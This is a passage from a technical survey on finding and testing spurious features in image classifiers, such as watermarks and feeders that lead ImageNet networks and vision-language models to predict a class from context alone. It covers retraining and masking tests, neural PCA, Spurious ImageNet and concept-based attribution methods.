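Retraining can also test whether a network relies on an artifact. Augmentative Class Artifact Compensation adds the artifact to training images of all classes. If a watermark appears equally often in every class, it no longer helps to predict any of them, so further training should weaken the network's association between the watermark and one class.

In 2019, Anders and colleagues tested a yellow watermark from the class "garbage truck" this way, using a subset of five ImageNet classes. They compared accuracies of 98.2% and 99.8%, and accuracy was 96.4% when all test images carried the watermark. Five classes have only 250 validation images, so the 1.6-point difference is about four images, and 96.4% accuracy means nine errors. Differences this small are weak evidence about how much the network depends on the watermark.

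The attribution maps changed more visibly in similar experiments with other artifacts. After the network was retrained with rounded corners on all images, the corners stopped supporting "stole" and eventually counted against it. Retraining can therefore replace one unwanted association with its opposite. The network's reliance on mannequin heads was harder to remove. The researchers pasted a few cut-out heads into the training images, and the network stopped using the head in one of two example photographs but not in the other.

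The revised study used 100 classes and added a control. Anders and colleagues started from the same VGG-16 network and trained one copy for ten more epochs (passes through the training images) with the artifact added and another copy on unmodified images. They then tested both copies on the original validation images and on versions that all contained the artifact.

| Artifact | Result when every validation image had it |
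|---|---|
| Jigsaw pattern | Control collapsed, while the retrained network reached about 50% accuracy |
| Chinese characters across "carton" images | Retrained network clearly better than the control |
| Mannequin head in "stole" | Retrained network slightly better |
| Yellow watermark in "garbage truck" | Both barely affected, with at most a very slight advantage for the retrained network |
| Rounded corners in "stole" | Neither noticeably affected |

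Retraining did not visibly reduce accuracy on the original images in any of these cases. The clear differences for "carton" and "jigsaw puzzle" are good evidence that these artifacts influence predictions. A smaller watermark at the bottom right of carton images, which also occurs in many other classes, had only a weak effect on both networks.

Anders and colleagues found the garbage truck result somewhat surprising, since the watermark forms a distinct cluster and receives high relevance. But a distinct cluster does not show how strongly predictions depend on a feature. Accuracy across 100 classes changes only when predictions change, so a small rise in the score for "garbage truck" would not show up in it.

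Comparing the retrained network with the control is more informative than a single accuracy figure, but it does not completely isolate the effect of the jigsaw pattern's association with the class. The pattern covers much of the image, and only the retrained network has learned to recognise objects through it, so part of that network's advantage may come from handling the obstruction better. A third network, trained with an unrelated overlay that covers the same area, would help separate the two effects.

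### When the edit itself disturbs the network

Removing an artifact means putting something in its place, and the replacement can itself change the prediction, as it did with the blacked-out brain scan. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet images and gave the images to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, especially "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". In one example, it classified a flatworm with blacked-out squares as a jigsaw puzzle.

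This is a particular problem for the artifacts discussed here, because black squares over the watermarks on carton photographs might add evidence for "carton" while removing the watermark. The two effects could cancel, and the network would then appear not to depend on the watermark. The bias should be smaller when the squares cover one small corner than when they cover half the image, as in Jain and colleagues' measurement of class frequencies. But ResNet-50 often changed its prediction even when they blacked out the least relevant squares first.

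Sridhar and colleagues describe a way to measure such a bias before relying on a removal test. It compares how often the network predicts each class on masked images, q_c, with how often it predicts that class on the originals, r_c:

bias = Σ_c q_c · ln(q_c / r_c)

If a two-class network predicts each class for half of the original images but predicts the first class for 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The bias is 0 if masking leaves the frequencies unchanged. Individual predictions can be unreliable even when the bias is low, because errors in opposite directions can leave the frequencies the same.

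Removal is cleaner with a vision transformer, which processes an image as separate patches. A researcher can leave out the patches that contain the artifact instead of painting over them. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer's predictions stayed spread across the classes, and it often kept its original answer even with large parts of the image missing. Retraining ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out reduced the problem, but the researcher is then testing a different network from the one under suspicion.

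Inpainting fills the gap with plausible content, which avoids black squares. *Corner Cases* (2025) uses it for the opposite test on ImageNet, removing the object instead of the suspected artifact. The inpainting model LaMa replaces the object, and the remaining accuracy indicates how well a classifier can identify the class from the surroundings. This test measures the effect of all spurious features together, so it can't attribute the result to a particular watermark. Any trace of the object left after inpainting would also make the classifier's reliance on the surroundings look larger than it is.

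Newer inpainting tools can change pixels far from the edited region. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) explains that latent-diffusion models compress and reconstruct the whole image, which subtly changes it everywhere. Copying the original pixels back outside the edited region removes this change there. The experiments tested detectors of AI-generated images, which are probably more sensitive to such traces than an object classifier, but the precaution takes almost no effort.

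For any of these methods, a useful control is to make the same edit where there is no artifact. If filling an empty corner lowers the probability of "garbage truck" as much as filling the corner that contains the yellow watermark, the drop comes from the edit itself rather than from removing the watermark. For an addition test, the equivalent control is to add an unrelated mark of the same size and colour in the same position.

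## Finding spurious features from class-weighted network features

Editing an image can test a feature only after someone suspects it. Clustering pixel maps can suggest candidates, but it works best for artifacts in a fixed place, and an object such as a bird feeder can appear anywhere in a photograph. Another family of statistics avoids this problem by using the network's last hidden layer, which keeps very little information about position.

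### Contributions in the last hidden layer

Most of this work uses ResNet-50, whose last hidden layer has 2,048 units. Each unit responds to some pattern, and its activation is an average over a 7 by 7 grid of positions. A feeder on the left of the picture therefore produces about the same activation as one on the right. The network multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products to get the score for class k:

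f_k(x) = w_k1 · φ_1(x) + w_k2 · φ_2(x) + … + w_kD · φ_D(x) + b_k

Here φ_j(x) is the activation of unit j for image x, w_kj is the unit's weight for class k, D is the number of units, and b_k is the bias for class k. Each product w_kj φ_j(x) is a class-weighted feature, the unit's contribution to the class score.

Suppose a network has only three such units, and a photograph shows a hummingbird at a feeder made of clear plastic with red, flower-shaped openings:

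| Unit responds to | Activation | Weight for "hummingbird" | Contribution | Weight for "bee" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird's body | 2.5 | 2 | 5 | −1 | −2.5 |
| Red petal shapes | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Clear plastic | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With a bias of 1 for both classes, the score is 13 for "hummingbird" and 0.5 for "bee". The bird contributes 5 to the hummingbird score and the feeder contributes 7.

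Layer-wise relevance propagation computes the same products in its first backward step, then continues towards the pixels. Stopping after that step loses the location of the evidence, but the split is exact and does not depend on a choice of propagation rule. The averaging can also hide an artifact such as a small watermark, which may affect only a few of the 49 positions and so barely change the average unless a unit responds to it strongly.

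### Five units per class

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, ranked the network's units for each class by their mean contribution to that class. They averaged each unit's activation over the training images that the network assigned to the class and multiplied the average by the unit's weight for the class. They then inspected the five highest-ranked units for each class.

The network was trained to be adversarially robust, using images with small alterations designed to mislead it. The units of such a network tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. The drawback is lower accuracy. This network reached only 57.9% on ImageNet, while an ordinary ResNet-50 can exceed 80%.

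Crowd workers judged what each unit responded to. They saw the five images that activated it most within the class, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and copies of the images altered to activate the unit even more. The altered copies helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the unit responded to the wires. The workers also saw a definition of the class and three example photographs. They then decided whether the pattern that activated the unit was part of the main object, a separate object or background. If at least three of five workers chose separate object or background, the unit counted as spurious for that class, and otherwise as core.

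The original study covered 232 classes, chosen from those on which several models were most or least accurate. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended it to all of ImageNet:

| | Original study | All of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Class-feature pairs | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Pairs labelled spurious | 160 | 630 |
| Classes with at least one spurious feature | 93 | 357 |
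| Classes with all five spurious | 3 | 15 |

In the original study, the three classes with only spurious features were "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt". Each "core" or "spurious" label applies to a pair of one class and one unit, because the same unit can be legitimate evidence for one class and spurious for another. For example, one unit that probably responds to mountains is core for "valley" and "volcano" but spurious for "marmot" and "ski".

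A longer list of units would probably have produced more spurious features. Singla and Feizi found at least 19 at every rank from first to fifth, with the most at the fourth and fifth. But inspecting more units would not overcome all of the method's limitations. Singla and Feizi warn that it may miss signals with no particular location in the image, such as gender, because heatmaps and altered images cannot show them.

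The labels are less reliable for spurious features than for core ones. In the extended study, other workers viewed 15 of the 260 images of the class that most activated a unit and checked whether the heatmaps kept highlighting the same thing. They confirmed this for 96% of core pairs but only 87% of spurious ones. For about one in eight spurious pairs, the pattern in the top five images may therefore not extend to more of the class.

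Singla and Feizi also tested how much an ordinary ResNet-50 depended on the highlighted regions. They added random noise to one region at a time, which disturbs a network less than blacking the region out. The network's accuracy on "drake" images was 95.4% without noise. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered it by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region, such as the duck's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

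"Drake" was an extreme case. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region did. This criterion is lenient because it compares a class's most important spurious region with its least important core region. The masks were also imprecise. Singla and colleagues show a spurious mask that covers much of the object as well as the background, so some of the lost accuracy may come from noise on the object. In the extended study, they instead enlarged the core masks and treated everything outside them as surroundings.

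### The hummingbird and its feeder

The noise test shows that water helps the network recognise a duck in the picture, but not whether the network would predict "drake" from water alone. A harmful spurious feature is one that can produce the class prediction by itself, with no object of that class in the image. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) set out to find such features across ImageNet.

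Their method, neural PCA, examines how the contributions vary within a class instead of how large they are on average. The name refers to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. If ψ(x) is the list of contributions for image x and ψ̄ is the mean list for the class, the covariance matrix is

C = (1/n) Σ (ψ(x_i) − ψ̄)(ψ(x_i) − ψ̄)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the n training images of the class. (Neuhaus and colleagues leave out the factor 1/n, which does not affect the directions.) The eigenvectors of C are the components, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component.

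To continue the example, suppose that 20% of the hummingbird photographs show a feeder. In these, the petal unit contributes 3 and the plastic unit contributes 4, while in all others both contribute 0. The bird unit contributes 6 on average, with a variance of 1, whether or not there is a feeder. The mean contributions are then 6, 0.6 and 0.8, and the components are:

| Component | Bird | Petals | Plastic | Variance |
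|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |

Component 1 combines the two feeder units because their contributions rise together. No single unit represents the feeder, but this component does.

The contribution of component l, with eigenvector v_l, to the class score is

α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (ψ(x) − ψ̄) · v_l

The photograph in the earlier table has the contributions (5, 3, 4), which differ from the mean by (−1, 2.4, 3.2). The dot product of this difference with component 1 is 0.6 × 2.4 + 0.8 × 3.2 = 4. The component's entries add up to 1.4, so α₁ is 1.4 × 4 = 5.6. The other two components contribute −1 and 0. Adding these three values to the mean contributions, which total 7.4, and the bias of 1 gives 13, the same class score as before.

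The sum of the entries matters because a large variation does not always affect the score. If one unit's contribution rises by exactly as much as another's falls, the entries cancel and α_l is always 0.

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 components per class, too many to inspect, so Neuhaus and colleagues reduced them to ten. They first kept the 128 components with the most variance and generated a synthetic image for each. Starting from plain grey, they changed the pixels in 200 steps to make α_l as large as possible, while limiting the total change to a Euclidean length of 30. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this limit allows a typical change of about 0.08 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. They then kept the ten components whose synthetic images the network gave the highest probability of belonging to the class.

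This selection favours harmful features. The procedure increases only one component's contribution, so a high probability for the whole class suggests that this component can produce the prediction largely by itself. Because the procedure starts from a grey image, anything recognisable in the result comes from the network, whereas Singla and Feizi altered photographs that already contained the pattern. Neuhaus and colleagues needed an adversarially robust network for this step, because on an ordinary network the procedure produces meaningless noise.

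A machine-learning researcher then looked at each component's synthetic image, the five training images with the largest α_l, and heatmaps for all six. The researcher marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

- The synthetic image mainly showed something other than the class object.
- All five training images showed the same thing.
- The heatmaps lay mostly off the class object.

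This took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and produced 337 spurious components. A second person checked these and removed the ones they disagreed with, which left 322 in 233 classes. The second check could remove false alarms but not recover components the first person had missed.

For "hummingbird", component 2 corresponds to the feeder, and its synthetic image shows a feeder and no bird. A feeder is visible in about 15% of the training images. Another 15% show part of a feeder, which component 3 detects.

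To test whether the feature was harmful in real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the nine million images in another dataset, OpenImages, by the component's contribution. Among the highest-ranked images, they found 77 without a hummingbird that the robust network and three ordinary networks all classified as hummingbirds. OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders, so many of these images show red flowers instead, and the researchers also searched Flickr for feeders. In two of their published examples, all four networks classified bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

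The ImageNet test set has no class for empty feeders, so it cannot show that a network mistakes them for hummingbirds. Other harmful features do cause test errors. For example, water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains but are more common in those of fireboats, so networks misclassify many fountains as fireboats.

Generated images provide a further check. *DiG-IN* (2023) uses an image generator to strengthen or weaken a single spurious component while leaving the class object almost unchanged. Changing the water jet of a fireboat or the foam around a great white shark considerably raised or lowered the network's confidence in the class.

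### Why the two lists differ

In the example, the bird unit contributes 6 on average, while the feeder units contribute only 0.6 and 0.8 because four fifths of the photographs have no feeder. Units with such small means might not rank in the top five of 2,048. But the feeder accounts for most of the variance, so it is the first component. Conversely, neural PCA cannot find a feature that contributes the same amount to every image, because its variance is zero even if its mean is high. The separability score τ has a similar weakness.

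Real features rarely contribute exactly the same amount every time. For example, Neuhaus and colleagues found a harmful feature for "puck" even though ice hockey players dominate that class's photographs.

The two studies used different robust networks, so Neuhaus and colleagues also applied neural PCA to Singla and Feizi's network. For "hummingbird", the feeder appeared among the top five components but not among the top five units. The units also overlapped more. For "badger", three of the five units had the same five top images. For "groom", four units responded to similar images, and the crowd workers labelled three of them spurious and one core. Principal components are perpendicular, which makes such duplicates less common, though "lumbermill" still had two overlapping pairs.

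The number 630 therefore counts units, and several of them can stand for the same visible feature. The studies also differ in what they inspected and what they accepted:

| | Salient ImageNet | Neural PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Mean contribution | Covariance of contributions |
| Inspected per class | 5 units | 10 components |
| Who decides | Majority of 5 crowd workers | 2 people, who must agree |
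| Feature must appear in an image generated from grey | No | Yes |
| Labelled spurious | 630 of 5,000 | 322 of 10,000 |
| Classes affected | 357 | 233 |

Neural PCA has the lower count mainly because its criteria are stricter. Singla and Feizi looked for any feature that is not part of the object, and many such features would not produce the prediction on their own.

Each list includes many classes that the other misses. Neuhaus and colleagues name 46 classes, including "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car", for which they found a harmful feature but Salient ImageNet lists no spurious feature. At most 187 of their 233 classes can therefore also be on the Salient ImageNet list, which leaves at least 170 classes that appear only on the latter. Together the lists cover at least 403 classes.

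Most published examples from both studies are backgrounds or accompanying objects, such as water, flowers, branches and graffiti. These are spurious features but usually not artifacts such as watermarks or borders, so neither study's count measures how many ImageNet classes have artifacts.

### Photographs of the feature without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set called Spurious ImageNet from 100 of their features, each from a different class. For each feature, it has 75 photographs from OpenImages that show the feature but not the class object, such as graffiti without a freight car. Two people had to agree that each image met this condition. The photographs are unedited, so they don't have the black squares and other disturbances that come with removing an object.

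The test computes an AUC for how well the network's predicted probability for the class separates ImageNet's validation images of the class from the 75 photographs. A network that recognises freight cars should always give images of freight cars a higher "freight car" probability than images of graffiti alone, for an AUC of 1. The mean AUC over the 100 classes summarises how much a network depends on these features.

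These are some of the results published in 2023. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes:

| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | – | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
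| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | – | 0.931 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped both architectures, plausibly because some of the spurious features are separate classes in that dataset. A network trained to distinguish flags from flagpoles can't treat a flag as sufficient evidence for a flagpole. Fine-tuning on the standard 1,000 classes, which don't require this distinction, usually removed part of the gain. Swin-B was among the exceptions, and its mean AUC rose from 0.808 to 0.877 after fine-tuning. Pretraining on hundreds of millions or billions of images from other sources brought similar gains but did not remove the problem either. EVA-G, the most accurate network in the comparison at 89.8%, had a mean AUC of 0.919.

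More accurate networks tended to do better, but architecture made no clear difference. Singla and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from noise tests on 42 models that transformers such as ViT depend more on an object's surroundings than convolutional networks do. Both findings may be correct, because the tests measure different things and the object is present in only one of them.

The test is harder than everyday use would be because Neuhaus and colleagues included only photographs that at least two of four networks misclassified as the class in question. This puts those four networks at a disadvantage, but it can't explain all the low scores, because ResNet-101 was not among them and reached only 0.748. They also collected 30 photographs without consulting any network. The robust ResNet-50 classified 6 of 10 bird feeders as hummingbirds, 8 of 10 canal scenes as gondolas and 7 of 10 US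 flags as flagpoles. These samples are small, but they show that the failures also occur on photographs that were not selected for causing them.

A network can also have a high AUC and still make many wrong predictions. If it gives every real quill a probability of 0.9 and every page of handwriting a probability of 0.6, the AUC is 1, yet the network classifies every page as a quill. The ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" but classified more than 70% of the handwriting photographs as quills. It would be useful to report the share of wrong predictions along with the AUC, because that share measures the harm directly.

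A correction called SpuFix subtracts the positive contributions of the known spurious components from the class score, without retraining. It raised the mean AUC of the robust ResNet-50 from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points, but the AUC gain was about 0.01 or less for most of the stronger networks.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work suggests that much of the dependence comes from a single internal feature. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a test of a vision transformer on seven Spurious ImageNet classes. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For each class, they identified the spurious feature in one image, such as graffiti for "freight car", and switched it off. The mean AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904,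 while accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A mean over seven classes isn't comparable with the means over 100 classes above, but the improvement shows that a feature identified in one image also mattered in others.

Vision-language models answer questions about an image instead of choosing one of 1,000 classes, so they can simply answer that the object is absent. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, showed four of them the Spurious ImageNet photographs and asked whether the class object was in the picture. The correct answer was always "no". These are the shares of "yes" answers, compared with those for random ImageNet images:

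| Model | Spurious ImageNet | Random images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.2 | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 12.5% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 0.3% |

All four models were right about most of the photographs, but the spurious feature made a false "yes" five to eleven times as likely. Warning the models about the strongest misleading cue for each class lowered the rate of false "yes" answers from 9.5% to 4.8% for Qwen2-VL, but only from 11.0% to 10.3% for Llama-3.2.

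A revised version of the study also tests Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026, on the same 100 classes but with different images. Hosseini and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest objects that often accompany each class, then used an object detector to find ImageNet photographs with and without these objects, none of them labelled as the class. Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "yes" for 18.8% of the photographs with the most misleading object and 1.9% of those without it. The rates for the older Qwen2-VL were 12.1% and 0.5%. This doesn't show that the newer model is worse, because the method picks the most misleading object separately for each model, and Hosseini and colleagues say that their results cannot be used to compare models directly. The gap between photographs with and without the object also looks larger because they report only the object with the biggest effect in each class.

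Searching a larger collection turns up many more failures. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched billions of web images for photographs in which a vision-language model reports an object that is not there. Across 380 kinds of object, including the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet, they found more than 950,000 such images for three models, in over 19,000 groups of similar pictures. Some groups have an obvious explanation, such as mountainsides where the model PaliGemma detected ptarmigans, which live there, but others are harder to explain, such as beads that it identified as leopards. An object detector checked that the objects were absent. In a manual check of 3,800 images found for PaliGemma, 5.2% did contain the object and another 7.8% were unclear.

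Augustin and colleagues also built a smaller benchmark, with human-checked labels, from images that had misled two other models. GPT-4o-mini wrongly reported the object in 23.3% of the images without it, compared with 3.2% on Spurious ImageNet. The difference is partly because the researchers chose Spurious ImageNet's images from those that had misled classifiers, and the new benchmark's from those that had misled vision-language models. A larger language model helped little, as images found for other models misled the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL 19% of the time and the 72-billion-parameter version 18%. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

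## Attribution statistics over learned concepts

A pixel map shows where in an image a network found its evidence, but not which features it used there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier of bird species. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the map highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but could not show whether the network relied on their colour or their shape. Maps for other species almost always highlighted the head or upper body too. Clustering such maps could therefore group together images in which the network used different features.

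The class-weighted features of the last hidden layer have the opposite weakness, because they separate patterns but lose their position. Several later methods keep both kinds of information. They attribute a prediction to concepts inside the network, then calculate class statistics from the results. In this literature, a concept is whatever a channel, a direction or a subspace (the space spanned by several directions) responds to, whether or not people have a word for it.

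### Relevance through selected channels

Concept relevance propagation works like layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), but it lets relevance pass only through chosen channels:

R_i←j(x | θ) = (z_ij / Σ_h z_hj) · δ_j · R_j(x | θ)

Here θ lists the class to explain and the chosen channels. The factor δ_j is 1 if unit j belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. In a layer with no chosen channels, δ_j is 1 for every unit.

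In the small network used earlier to explain LRP, the relevances that reached the pixels through hidden units A and B form two such maps. Their sums, 8 and 2, are the units' contributions to the score. Summing the map for every channel in a layer gives each image a list of numbers, its concept relevance vector.

Researchers usually find out what a channel responds to by looking at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images in which the channel has the highest relevance for a class. The two selections can differ considerably. In one version of VGG-16, several channels responded to buttons and keys on both laptops and remote controls, so they would have looked interchangeable from their activations alone. However, the channels for round buttons supported the class "remote control" and a channel for keyboard keys opposed it, while for "laptop" the signs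 were almost reversed.

The same approach can trace an artifact from one class to others. In a photograph from the class "safe", the pixel map highlighted a band across the middle that contained a watermark. Several channels responded to its white strokes. Switching off the 20 most relevant ones showed that they supported the prediction, but the network could still recognise the safe without them. Achtibat and colleagues then searched for other classes in which one of these channels, number 361, had high relevance. They found similar watermarks in "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", some of them hard to see. SpRAy analyses each class separately, so it would not link the artifact across classes by itself.

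Channel 361 also detects a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Deleting the channel would remove legitimate evidence for those classes, so a correction has to target specific channel-class pairs.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether these explanations help people. They trained one network to use a thick black border and another to ignore it, then asked participants whether the border had affected a prediction. Each group of 25 people saw one type of explanation:

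| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM, a coarser heatmap method | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients, a pixel map method | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Concept explanations were clearly the most useful, but they still led to a false alarm in more than a quarter of the cases where the border had no effect. Participants who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing, yet were the most confident in their answers. All participants knew which artifact to look for, so the experiment does not show that they would have discovered it without being told.

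### Prototypes and unusual predictions

Concept relevance vectors can replace pixel maps as the input to a search for groups. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, introduced prototypical concept-based explanations, which describe the vectors of a class as a mixture of Gaussian distributions:

p(ν) = Σ_i λ_i · N(ν; μ_i, Σ_i)

N(ν; μ, Σ) = exp(−½ (ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ)) / √((2π)ⁿ det Σ)

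The vector ν contains the relevances of n concepts in one image. Each Gaussian in the mixture has a mean μ_i, a covariance matrix Σ_i and a weight λ_i, and the weights add up to 1. Each mean is a prototype that represents a typical way the network recognises the class. The log-likelihood, log p(ν), measures how ordinary a prediction is, and the difference ν − μ_i shows which concepts the network used more or less than in the prototype.

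Suppose the class "carton" has two concepts, cardboard and a watermark. One prototype, with a weight of 0.8, has relevances of 6 for cardboard and 0 for the watermark. The other, with a weight of 0.2, has a relevance of 4 for each. Around each prototype, the two relevances each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated.

| Image | Cardboard | Watermark | Closest prototype | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
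| Ordinary carton | 6 | 1 | Plain | −2.6 |
| Carton with watermark | 4 | 3 | Watermarked | −3.9 |
| Carton mostly hidden by a cat | 2 | 0 | Plain | −10.0 |

The third image stands out. It differs from the plain prototype by (−4, 0), which means that cardboard contributed unusually little. The watermarked image looks almost ordinary because a fifth of the class resembles it. A search for unusual predictions would therefore miss a common artifact, which is why Dreyer and colleagues recommend examining the prototypes too.

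They found both kinds of problem in the real "carton" class. A watermark was the most characteristic concept of the class prototype. A group of unusual images showed cats sitting in cartons, and the network used the cat as evidence for the carton. When they allowed more prototypes, the cat images got their own prototype. In other classes, prototypes exposed wrong labels, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat" and buses labelled "passenger car". "Windsor tie" contained so many low-resolution photographs that the network learned to use blur as evidence for a tie.

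These discoveries came from looking at prototypes. The quantitative test used animal species as ground truth, with no artifact labels. Dreyer and colleagues fitted eight prototypes to eight related species and assigned new images to the closest one. With relevances from LRP, 56% to 71% of the assignments were correct, depending on the network. With the highest activation in each channel, 28% to 40% were correct, compared with 12.5% by chance. This is good evidence for using relevance instead of activation, but it doesn't show how often a prototype would reveal a watermark.

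Rare artifacts are particularly difficult because, as Dreyer and colleagues warn, covariance estimates become unstable when there are few images. A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 separate variances and covariances, while an ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images. A dozen watermarked photographs are too few to fit a reliable Gaussian of their own. The user must also choose the number of prototypes, much as SpRAy requires a choice of clusters.

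### Subspaces for overlapping evidence

A single channel may respond to several patterns, and one pattern may activate several channels, as the watermark on the safe did. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, therefore search for combinations of channels. They use two vectors from a layer of the network. The vector a contains the activations, and c contains each unit's relevance divided by its activation, which describes how the class score responds to that unit. If the columns of U_k are the perpendicular directions that span subspace k, its relevance is

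R_k = (U_kᵀ a)ᵀ (U_kᵀ c)

When the subspaces together cover the whole layer, their relevances add up to the layer's total.

Their first method, principal relevant component analysis, looks for the one subspace that contributes most on average:

maximise E[(Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc)], subject to UᵀU = I

The solution is the set of eigenvectors of E[acᵀ + caᵀ] with the largest eigenvalues. If c equalled a, this would be ordinary principal component analysis without subtracting the mean, which favours directions with large activations even if the class score does not depend on them. Neural PCA, described earlier, also uses the class score, but it finds directions of high variation in the last hidden layer rather than directions of high average relevance.

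Their second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis, divides the layer into several subspaces that capture different evidence. It replaces negative relevances with zero and maximises

J = ((1/K) Σ_k √m_k)², with m_k = √((1/N) Σ_n R_kn²)

where K is the number of subspaces, N is the number of data points and R_kn is the relevance of subspace k for data point n. Squaring the relevances rewards a subspace that contributes a lot to some images and little to others. Taking the square root of m_k rewards a balance between the subspaces.

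Two images can each have a total relevance of 4, with all the evidence coming from cardboard in the first and from a watermark in the second.

| Division into two subspaces | Relevances in the first image | Relevances in the second image | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard and watermark separate | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2.83 |
| Both mixed equally | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| Everything in one subspace | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 1 |

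The objective favours the first division without labels for cardboard or watermarks. In real photographs the evidence overlaps much more, so the separation is less clean.

Chormai and colleagues applied the method to VGG-16 and the carton watermark, using four subspaces. They saw from the heatmaps that the fourth subspace responded to the watermark. They then labelled 100 other carton photographs by hand, 42 of which had the watermark. The relevance of the fourth subspace separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best cluster from a version of SpRAy.

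This supports the method, but the margin is uncertain because the test covers only one class and 100 images. Each AUC has a standard error of about 0.03 to 0.04 by a standard formula. The comparison also used k-means directly on the pixel maps instead of SpRAy's usual spectral clustering. On the other hand, these watermarks usually appear in the centre of the image, which suits a method that compares pixel positions. Chormai and colleagues expect a larger advantage for artifacts whose position varies between images.

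An intervention provided further evidence. Adding watermarks to a quarter of the validation images in four classes that the network tends to confuse with "carton" lowered accuracy on the five-class task from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the fourth subspace's contribution from the carton score recovered 3.6 percentage points, and retraining the last layer recovered 4.8. The subtraction covered only relevance above the class average, because the subspace still contained some evidence unrelated to the watermark.

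### Automating the final judgement

In all of these methods, a person looks at the result and decides whether a concept belongs to the class. Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to automate this judgement.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, describe their method as "operating without human input". SemanticLens collects the image regions that most activate each neuron and passes them to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. The average of these representations, ϑ_k, describes neuron k and can be compared with written descriptions. The alignment with valid features is

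a_valid = max_v [s(v, ϑ_k) − s(v₀, ϑ_k)]

where v runs over descriptions of valid features, v₀ represents an empty text, and s is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The alignment with spurious features uses a second list of descriptions. If a neuron has a similarity of 0.30 to "palm tree", 0.18 to "curved horns" and 0.20 to the empty text, its spurious alignment is 0.10 and its valid alignment is −0.02.

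The comparison is automatic, but a person writes both lists. For the ImageNet class "ox", the valid list included curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the spurious list included palm trees, watermarks and Indian people. Dreyer and colleagues had found these three spurious concepts by manually inspecting neurons that matched none of their original descriptions.

They tested the result on generated pictures that contained spurious features but no ox. When a picture showed an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart alone, the "ox" score separated real ox photographs from the generated pictures with an AUC above 0.98. When all three appeared together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five classes in more than half of the pictures. The cues clearly have a cumulative effect, but a place in the top five is a weaker result than a prediction of "ox", and a spurious feature counts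 as harmful only if it makes the network predict the class.

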